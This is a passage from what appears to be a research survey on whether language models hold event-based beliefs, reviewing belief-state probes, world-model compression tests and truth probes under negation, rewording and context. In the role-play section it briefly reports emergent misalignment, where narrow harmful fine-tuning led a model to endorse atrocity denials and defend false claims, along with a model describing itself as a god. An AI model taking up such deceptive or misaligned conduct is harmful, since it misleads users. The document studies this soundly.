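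Holliday has a good argument that the original axiom was too strong. Consider the claim "a nuclear weapon will end the war, but we do not believe that a nuclear weapon will end the war." No rational person can believe this about themselves, so "we do not believe this claim" is true in every state. The belief version of plausibility then implies that anyone who believes Ω is aware of the claim. But many people at the start of the Second World War had surely never conceived of it. He compares the mistake to thinking that a student who is aware of a number must also be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it.

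The change makes the theorem harmless but the crucial pair much harder to test. By Holliday's principle linking events and sentences, a model that accepts "it is raining or it is not raining" may already know the event that ¬kus expresses, even if it rejects or cannot understand ¬kus.

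## Networks trained on processes whose hidden states are known

Event sufficiency is hard to test on a network when nobody knows which states to use. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining a process with known states, training a network only on the symbols the process emits, and then looking for the states in the network's activations. If any trained networks have event-based content, these networks should.

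In these experiments, the activations often contain a probability for each hidden state. The results are mixed on whether a network treats two histories alike when both lead to the same state.

### A three-state example

A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. We can name its three hidden states S0, S1 and SR, after what each emits next.

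An observer who knows these rules but not the starting point gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each symbol, the observer updates in three steps:

1. Multiply each state's probability by the chance that the process emits the observed symbol from that state.
2. Assign the result to the state that the process enters next.
3. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

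In matrix form, the update is η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**), where η is the row of current state probabilities, T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones.

Suppose the first symbol is 1. S0 cannot have emitted it. S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, so SR gets S1's full probability of 1/3. SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, so S0 gets 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 1/3 for S0 and 2/3 for SR. If a 0 follows, S0 and S1 each get 1/2. If another 0 follows, only S0 can have emitted it, so the process is now in S1.

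| History | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the readout for a sentence is the total probability of the hidden states where it is true. "The process is in S0 or S1", "the process is not in SR" and "the next symbol is already determined" are true in the same two states, S0 and S1. After the history 1, each sentence gets 1/3 + 0 = 1/3. The readouts must agree because they are the same sum, so the test condition for event sufficiency holds by construction.

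The three sentences would get the same probability even if the probe were wrong. If it returned 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 after some history, each sentence would get 0.7. Researchers can, however, test whether the network's activations contain the distribution at all.

### Finding the distribution in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol of a process. The training data did not include the hidden states. For every input, they used the update rule to compute the correct probability distribution over the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to that distribution, which amounts to one probe per hidden state.

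Their first process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. We can plot each distribution over them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the distributions that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from 64 activations in the final layer. A map fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on held-out inputs. When the researchers shuffled which distribution belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

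In Mess3, the distribution over hidden states can be worked out from the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would look the same as one that represented the distribution. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 possible distributions give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the decoded points closely followed distances between the correct distributions (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole distribution, but the layers combined did.

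The three-state example shows why a network would keep more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. After either 01 or 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the history was 01, and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 if it was 10. A network that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next symbol just as well, but would be worse at predicting the one after.

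Those networks were tiny, and their processes had at most five hidden states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found similar structure in ordinary language models. They prompted six open-weight models with sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models had to work out those rules from the prompt. Linear maps recovered the correct distributions with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the encoded distribution with another moved the models' predictions towards those the new distribution implied, while inserting a random distribution did not. However, the researchers chose processes that the models predicted well. They also could not rule out that the edits worked only through the part of the distribution that fixes the next symbol.

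A network may also use a coarser set of states than the experimenter does. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running side by side, with each combination of outputs merged into a single token. A distribution over all the joint states varies in 242 dimensions, but tracking the five processes separately takes only ten. The networks' activations came to occupy about ten dimensions. Tracking the processes separately did not reduce accuracy when they were independent. Early in training, however, the networks also tracked correlated processes separately, and lost some accuracy as a result.

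That shortcut affects which events a network can have beliefs about. If two switches always match and are equally likely to be on or off, a network that tracks them separately gives each a probability of 1/2 of being on. Treating them as independent then gives "the switches match" a probability of 1/2, when the correct probability is 1. The experimenter can still compute a probability for this event, but the activations don't contain the information needed to get it right.

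In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. The linear fit was almost perfect (R² of at least 0.992 for each). When they replaced the network's encoded belief about one process, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Steering was not effective for some other pairs of processes.

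Networks can both encode and use distributions over hidden states, but these distributions cannot represent unawareness. Because the correct probabilities always sum to 1, the values from a linear map fitted to them do too. The set of all states therefore always gets probability 1, and a modeller who equates belief with high probability has accepted necessitation, whatever the network's activations are.

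### Two histories that lead to one state

In the three-state example, 00 and 100 both show that the process is in S1. An ideal observer treats them alike from then on, but a network might not. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for this, called sequence compression, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

Their main example is a set of transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The map has 4,580 intersections, and a state is a pair of current intersection and destination, which gives about 21 million states. The test has four steps:

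1. Choose a state and two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check whether the network also gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route.
4. Count the pair as a success only if all 30 continuations pass.

The test compares two contexts that the modeller assigns to the same state, which event sufficiency does not do. If the network accepts a continuation after only one of them, the modeller has to assign the two contexts to different states to keep the real-states assumption. The score is the share of successes.

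A network that ignores its input would easily pass the sequence compression test, so Vafa and colleagues also measured distinction, which is whether the network accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different states. "Distinction recall" is the share of the true differences that the network detects.

| Training data | Top predicted move is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
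|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. For the board game Othello, a model trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression, but one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

A model can predict well and still score low. In the traffic data, a taxi's route so far is evidence about which streets are slow, so a good model should predict different continuations after different routes. Similarly, the opening moves of a championship game may reveal something about the players. In such cases the intersection or the board is only part of the state of the process that generated the data. This cannot explain the score of 0.10 for shortest paths, because the current intersection and destination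 determine the shortest route, apart from ties.

### Why near-perfect prediction can coexist with failure

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered all the states if, after every history, it correctly classifies every next move as legal or illegal. Near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less. They illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

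Small errors also accumulate, because a single disagreement fails the pair. If a continuation has 80 moves, 30 continuations contain 2,400 moves, and one independent disagreement per 3,500 moves would fail about half of the pairs. Consistent with this, the network trained on random walks scores 100% when the test covers only one move ahead, compared with 50% on the full test. The cut-off also causes some failures, since a move with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement.

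There is also reason to expect real differences between histories. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so training it to predict the next token doesn't force it to summarise the past in one place. They prove that the final-layer activations must contain such a summary if the network also learns to predict its own next activations from the current ones and the next token.

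In practice, this extra training objective helped only a little. Teoh and colleagues trained new models on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. A standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and one with the extra objective scored 0.71. Every model scored 100% on the next-move test. A network trained to predict several moves at once scored 0.64 on compression, essentially the same as the standard transformer, although *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this training raises the score.

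Networks trained on simple artificial languages provide separate evidence. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), a transformer predicted a permitted symbol 98.3% of the time for one language, but its activations for different states were mixed together. For two languages that it predicted perfectly, the states were cleanly separated. Writing out intermediate steps may help transformers recover the states. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares which neurons are active after two prompts that lead to the same state, and concludes that transformers trained to write out such steps do recover the states.

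### Does a low score mean that the network has the wrong states?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi models were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the random-walk model's activations. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to shift the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, the model chose the move that led to the goal from the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

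Of the 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, 94 failed. In all 146, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. After many moves, with the goal still far away, the signal for the current position weakened. Since thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions of activation space, signals for wrong intersections could then interfere and produce illegal moves.

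A controlled version of the test supports this explanation. Beckmann and colleagues kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. Both routes in a pair still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases.

This reply is convincing but incomplete for the random-walk model. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so weak position signals at that layer do not fully explain the low score. The reply also doesn't extend to the other two taxi models, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode fewer than a fifth of the intersections. Even in the random-walk model, a modeller can leave the route out of the state if the readout is the decoded intersection, but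 not if it is the set of continuations that the network accepts.

Decoded states do not always have a causal role either. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and tried to provoke illegal moves from them. All of the models made errors. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the opponent chose moves to provoke errors, the model made an illegal move in 97% of games.

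Balogh and Jelasity also used probes that read the board position from the activations. If a model relied on the decoded position, an opponent that steered the game towards positions the probe misread should cause many illegal moves. For the same model, this strategy led to an illegal move in 54% of games, less often than random play did (67%). They conclude that the decoded positions have no causal role in most of their models.

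### From hidden states to sentences

Networks trained on hidden Markov processes receive symbols, never sentences such as "the process is not in SR". The experimenter forms the sentences and adds up the probabilities. Even if a network encoded a perfect distribution over hidden states, which would be event-based, its answers to questions might not be. If someone taught it to answer questions, it could answer "is it in SR?" differently from "is it false that it is not in SR?".

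The experimenter also chooses the hidden states. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes generate the same sequences of symbols. They expect networks to represent the smallest one, but a good linear fit to one set of states doesn't exclude others. Balcells and colleagues trained probes on activations from one process to read off the distributions for a related process with different parameters. The probes did better than the mathematical relationship between the two sets of distributions would allow, so the activations contained some information not specific to the process in the prompt.

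Without a known process, the search is much harder. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for distributions over unknown states in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model, and found 13 candidate groups of features. Only a few groups predicted anything better than their individual features did, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Good predictions are not a reliable guide to the states either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately but predicted forces that followed a nonsensical law.

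One experiment in this literature does use sentences. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements compatible with the statements so far. With the seats in a row, "Person B is two seats away from Person C" and "Person A is sitting in seat 2" leave the same two arrangements, so they express the same event. The researchers gave a model two equivalent sets of statements, asked after each set whether the same five further statements were possible, and counted a success only if the answers matched for all five.

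GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution, but it succeeded on only 21% of these comparisons. If its five answers were independent, a 21% success rate implies a mismatch on about 27% of individual questions. The other models' success rates ranged from 8% to 53%. According to the paper's text, none exceeded 40%, but its results list 53% for Qwen 1.5 110B. The mismatches are failures to treat equivalent descriptions alike, although the score doesn't subtract those that would occur if a model answered the same prompt twice.

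## Truth probes under negation, rewording and changes of context

Researchers can look for something like belief in a language model's activations one sentence at a time, usually with a truth probe, a classifier fitted to separate true sentences from false ones. If the probe's score is taken as the measure of belief, event sufficiency requires equal scores for any two sentences that are true in the same states. Few experiments compare such pairs. Most test whether a probe still works on negated sentences, on reworded ones or in a new context, which is a less direct test of the assumption.

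### Training a truth probe

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, follow what has become the standard procedure:

1. Collect short statements whose truth values are known. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is true, and "The Spanish word 'con' means 'to speak'" is false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at the last token. In these models a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token is the only one whose activations can reflect the whole statement.
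3. Choose the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group.
4. Fit a probe to most of the statements and keep the rest for testing.

The weights of the simplest probe, called mass-mean, are the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Bao and colleagues also used two other linear probes and a small neural network.

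They repeated the procedure on a model with random weights to check that the pattern did not come from the probes themselves. The AUROC fell from 1.0 for all four probes to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been using something that pretraining put in the activations. That property need not be truth, because a probe would work equally well with any property that accompanies truth in the statements used to train it.

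### Negated statements

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as city locations and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as passed if the AUROC was above 0.5. The models are from Meta's open-weight Llama family, and the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
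|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 |

The trend is clear, but the pass mark is very low. A probe with no information about negated statements would exceed 0.5 about half the time, so it would pass at least four of six independent topics about a third of the time. It would pass all six only about once in 64 attempts, and fail all six equally rarely. The results at the two ends of the table are therefore stronger evidence than those in the middle.

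Failing all six is odd, since it suggests that the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

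For example, suppose a layer encodes two numbers for each statement about a city and a country. The first is *a* if the city is in the country and −*a* if it is not, and the second is *b* if the statement is true and −*b* if it is false. In affirmative statements the two numbers always have the same sign, so a mass-mean probe trained on these statements gives the first number a weight of 2*a* and the second a weight of 2*b*.

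| Statement | City and country match | Truth | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | *a* | *b* | 2*a*² + 2*b*² |
| Paris is in Australia | −*a* | −*b* | −2*a*² − 2*b*² |
| Paris is not in Australia | −*a* | *b* | 2*b*² − 2*a*² |
| Paris is not in France | *a* | −*b* | 2*a*² − 2*b*² |

The probe's AUROC on negated statements is 0 if *a* is larger than *b*, because the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, and 1 if *b* is larger. In both cases the second number separates true from false perfectly, and a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together would use only that number.

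Poulis and colleagues measured something close to *a* and *b*. They estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much along one that does not. At layer 7, the first share was about 0.38 and the second about 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in the middle layers the second was larger. Bao and colleagues probed the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, so the choice of layer may explain why these models failed on the two topics.

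### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier reported that truth probes fail on negated statements and concluded that the probing methods were inadequate. Bao and colleagues attribute these failures to the models instead. All of their probes, including the simplest, worked on the most capable model, and the choice of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards.

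*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the best evidence on this dispute because it compares models before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock trained one probe on simple statements about cities and another on negated ones. He measured how well they separated true from false using d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a probe ranks false statements above true ones. In two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the probe trained on simple statements scored −1.28 and −1.43 on negated statements. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the same kind of probe scored +0.69 and +3.05. The probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly both before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock suggests that the probe trained on simple statements had picked up whether the city and country belong together, as in the example above.

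So Bao and colleagues are right that the model matters, and a model can change without getting larger. But an inverted probe does not show that the model lacks a consistent representation of truth. The affirmative statements do not determine a single direction for the probe, and training produces a mixture of properties, weighted towards whichever is stronger in that layer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also fault the trained probe, because new probes they trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes more generally, from a different failure, that finding out what a probe measures requires test cases that have one candidate property but not another.

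*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have many truth directions, some valid in every domain and others in only one. If so, a researcher who wants to use a probe score to measure belief has to say which direction represents belief.

### What negation and conjunction test

A sentence and its negation are never true in the same state, so they express different events. An agent that believed both would be incoherent, but event sufficiency would allow it. So even a perfect inversion under negation does not violate event sufficiency.

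Some probes are coherent under negation because of how researchers compute the score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) presents each claim twice, once described as correct and once as incorrect. If the raw probe scores for the two versions are p⁺ and p⁻, the claim's final score is ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺). Suppose the raw scores are 0.9 and 0.7, which is incoherent because both are high. The final score is 0.6. Negating the claim swaps the raw scores, which gives ½(1 − 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.4. The final scores for a claim and its negation always sum to 1, and negating twice returns the original score. The formula helps reduce the influence of the words "correct" and "incorrect", but it also guarantees this agreement, so the agreement is not evidence about the model.

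Results for "and" and "or" are also easy to overrate. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with single affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements. All the probes passed, although on three topics they did noticeably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions. Poulis and colleagues' probe, trained on single statements, also worked well on conjunctions.

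A probe could pass both tests without any information about the connective. Suppose true statements score 1, false ones score 0, and any compound scores the average of its parts:

| Truth values of the parts | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | True | True |
| One true | 0.5 | False | True |
| Neither true | 0 | False | False |

Every true conjunction scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for disjunctions, so the AUROC is 1 for each set. Yet when only one part is true, "A and B" and "A or B" get the same score, even though the first is false and the second is true. A better test would put conjunctions and disjunctions in one set and use the same cut-off for both.

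Testing event sufficiency requires different pairs, whose sentences are true in the same states, such as "A and B" with "B and A", a sentence with its double negation, a conditional with its contrapositive, or a sentence with a paraphrase. None of these negation and conjunction experiments compares probe scores within such matched pairs. The closest case is from Poulis and colleagues, whose data include statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is equivalent to "Paris is in France and Marseille is in France." A probe trained on single statements worked on both forms, and the researchers suspect that the model handles the first by checking the two cities separately. But they did not match items across the two forms, so a high AUROC on each set does not show whether equivalent sentences get the same score.

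### Rewording

Paraphrases are easier to produce than contrapositives, and the evidence from them is less favourable to event-based content. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. The study examined five models fine-tuned on incorrect answers and found an "honesty direction" in their activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. It then applied the same direction to 106 held-out questions in three reworded forms: with substituted words, with changed sentence structure, and after translation into another language and back.

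The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model and for every kind of rewording. It would have stayed the same if each reworded item had kept the score of its original. A fall this large means that many scores changed a great deal, so this readout clearly violates the condition. Whether the readout measures belief is less clear. Fine-tuning may have tied the direction to the wording of the training questions, in which case the failure comes from a poor probe in a specially altered model.

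Haller and colleagues avoided that problem by training and testing new probes on each wording, in ten models from four families. They altered four sets of factual statements by adding typing errors or stray punctuation, inverting the word order in the style of Yoda, or translating them into French or Spanish. On the simplest dataset, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but relative to that rise it lowered the AUROC more than any other change did.

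Each wording had its own probe, so this experiment does not compare the scores of equivalent sentences. But a linear probe that gave every statement and its reworded version the same score would have the same AUROC on both sets, so it could do no better on the originals than the best linear probe does on the reworded versions. If separability really falls with rewording, no linear probe in that layer can be as accurate as the original probe and also give both wordings the same score. This argument assumes that training found nearly the best probe for each set.

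A defender of event-based content could reply that the model failed to understand the altered sentences. This is plausible for heavy typing errors but less so for French, since a model that converses in French presumably understands "Paris est en France", although translation errors may explain part of the drop. Haller and colleagues also found evidence against this reply. When they repeated the analysis using only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, separability fell about as steeply.

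Larger models are not reliably more stable under rewording. Among the models that Haller and colleagues compared, the decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and shallowest in Gemma-3 4B, one of the smallest. The same 70B model did best in the negation tests of Bao and colleagues, so consistency under negation and stability under rewording may be separate properties.

### Relevant and irrelevant context

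Changing the context cannot by itself reveal a violation of event sufficiency. But if a probe's score changes when the new text gives the model no evidence, the modeller has to include that text in the description of the state.

Schouten and colleagues tested both kinds of change in the same experiment on Llama 2 and OLMo models. They scored a hypothesis on its own and after a premise. For instance, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet." They also tried swapping the premise for an unrelated one and replacing its content with random characters.

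The scores changed as they should when relevant premises were added. In one set-up, with science questions and a probe trained without premises on Llama2-7b, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for supported hypotheses and fell to 0.24 for contradicted ones. In Llama2-13b, shifting a premise's activations towards "false" lowered the scores of the hypotheses it supported by up to about ten percentage points, so the model apparently uses the direction in drawing inferences.

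The irrelevant premises should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues found that random characters moved this probe's score 1.04 times as far as the real premise did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe with relevant premises present roughly halved the first ratio and cut the second to about 0.6.

Bao and colleagues report a result that appears to contradict this, but both results can be right. When they put five worked examples before a multiple-choice question, the AUROC was almost the same whether all five answers were correct or the last three were wrong. AUROC would not change if a context raised or lowered every score together, whereas Schouten and colleagues measured how each score moved. A readout for event sufficiency needs the stability that Schouten and colleagues did not find.

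An instruction can have similar effects. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". The added text provides no evidence about whether the statement is true, so only the presentation changed. For simple factual statements, probes trained with and without the question pointed in almost unrelated directions. Such probes can still give the same verdicts, but in some layers a probe trained on bare statements also lost much of its accuracy when the question was present. Probes trained with differently worded instructions resembled each other, which suggests that being asked to judge matters more than how the request is phrased. This complicates probing for beliefs about testing, because asking the model to assess a sentence is itself a change of context.

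### Changes over a conversation

The largest context effects come from conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They asked yes/no questions, supplied each of the two answers in turn, and recorded the activations at the answer. They used a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question, they subtracted the non-factual answer's probe score from the factual answer's, then summed the differences over all questions. A negative total means that the non-factual answers scored higher overall.

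They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two reversed examples, the total became negative even for basic science. The instruction changes which answer is appropriate but gives no evidence about science, so the probe had been tracking something closer to the expected answer. They then trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, which made it robust to this prompt.

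In longer conversations, the new probe's scores still reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. In one conversation, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, a model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers inserted both conversations as though Gemma had produced them. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as a story, had very little effect on the scores.

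In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, one on each side, and the scores swing back and forth depending on which copy is speaking. This makes it unlikely that the scores change in response to evidence in the conversation, such as someone's assertion that the model is conscious. By the middle of the argument, the text contains the case for both sides whoever speaks next, and scores that tracked this accumulating evidence should not reverse at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and they are reluctant to call them beliefs.

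A modeller can accommodate this by including the current role in each state. The experiment does not test whether logically equivalent sentences still get equal scores within a single turn. Because the reversals depended on topic, a good test would compare a claim about chakras with a logically equivalent one worded like a general question about the human body. If only the first claim's score reverses, the readout depends on what a sentence is about as well as on the states in which it is true, as in the two-component account of Hawke and colleagues.

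### Playing a character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller changes when models played historical characters, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* The researchers wrote false statements that a character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and compared them with equally false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. On their probe's scale, the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

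Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time. Statements the character would have believed moved up the scale by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which also trains the model to describe itself in character, moved them up by 0.12. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. False statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and when challenged, the model defended false claims of all kinds 56% of the time.

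Prompting a model to be Darwin gives it no evidence for the aether, so the prompt changed only the presentation. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it alters the network itself. Any difference before and after fine-tuning is therefore a difference between two agents, and event sufficiency does not concern whether two agents agree.

Even the prompts had a selective effect. For all fifteen characters, they lowered the scores of false statements less, on average, when the character would have believed them. The readout therefore reflected the character to some extent, although the statements stayed on the false side.

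The scores reversed for Lampinen and colleagues but hardly moved for Sturgeon and colleagues. The prompts are a likelier explanation than the point at which each team read the activations. The reversed conversations already contained the disputed claims, asserted in the model's voice, whereas the character prompts mostly described a person and an era. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement by the user. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the role-play results were similar when the researchers put the statements in the model's turn.

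In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measure stability using statements with no real truth value, some about well-known fictional places ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others about invented names. In the probing experiment, they relabel one of these groups as true, retrain the probe, and count how many real truths it no longer classifies as true. The model receives the same sentences as before and its activations do not change, so the count measures how sensitive the probe is to its labels. It can easily be misread as measuring how the model responds to changes in evidence or presentation.

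Their prompting experiment does change the context, by putting 100 of these statements before a question about a real fact. Invented statements generally destabilised the models more than fictional ones, and the models often stopped affirming more than half of the truths they had previously affirmed. A list of imaginary towns is no evidence about whether Surat is in India, so this again looks like an effect of presentation.

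### Whether contradictions share one content

Fritz and Lederman's second triviality result relies on the claim that all contradictions express the same event, whatever their subject matter. Lee's *When Language Describes the Impossible* (2026) gives a little evidence on how a language model handles such sentences.

Lee tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had a central statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same subject. For example, the control for a statement that one figure is perfectly square and perfectly circular at the same time was "A square is drawn inside a circle." Lee trained probes to separate the coherent statements from the rest, and never tested a probe on a case it had been trained on.

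The probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two groups) peaked at 0.79 in layer 18, compared with 0.5 for chance. Classifiers that used only the length or the wording of the statements reached at most 0.54. Some signal of incoherence therefore generalises from one case to another, as one would expect if contradictions had a common content.

The result falls well short of showing that they do. Every coherent statement in the study was a control and every incoherent one was a central statement or a rewording, so the probe may have detected some other difference between Lee's controls and the rest. All the data come from 17 cases in one small model. The incoherent group is also mixed, with only 24 of its 68 statements labelled contradictions. Others are paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value and so violates the real-states assumption instead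 of expressing the empty event. The group also includes the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, which is not a contradiction.

Even if better data showed that a model marks all contradictions as incoherent, the model might still represent each as having its own content, just as a reader can recognise two sentences as false without taking them to mean the same thing. Showing that contradictions share a single content would require evidence that the model treats those about different subjects as interchangeable, for example that replacing one with another leaves its later inferences unchanged.

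Arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because every correct equation expresses Ω and every incorrect one expresses the empty event. At the layer that Poulis and colleagues examined most closely, a linear probe separated correct from incorrect equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". The two groups overlapped more as the number of operations rose to two and then three. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Equations with the same content therefore got quite different scores. The defender's reply is stronger here because the failures grew with the number of steps, so the model may not have worked out which event the longer equations express. A probe that reads only the last token could also miss a result stored elsewhere.

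### Truth, likelihood and coherence

The probes in all of these experiments may measure something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes might track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, but reply that such probes generalise well to other kinds of statements. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture the overlap between facts and what people widely accept.

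A probe whose scores are coherent under negation does not necessarily track truth. Some methods train a probe without labels, requiring only that the scores for a statement and its negation sum to 1 and are not both close to 0.5. Schouten and colleagues report a proof by Farquhar and others that, for any probe found this way, an arbitrary probe meets these requirements equally well. For example, whether a particular person would agree with a statement also tends to reverse when the statement is negated. Labelling statements as true or false helps only if the labelled set includes statements on which truth and such other properties differ.

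The probes may be tracking how likely a text is, which would fit several of the findings. Haller and colleagues found that separability fell as the text became more unexpected, as it would if the probes relied on familiar phrasing. Sentences about the aether are also more likely in a text written as Darwin, which could explain why the prompts lowered the scores of those sentences less. However, translation reduced separability without making the text much less expected. Laubrock's probes also separated true negations from false ones perfectly, even though a crude measure of how often a city and a country occur together would favour the false ones.

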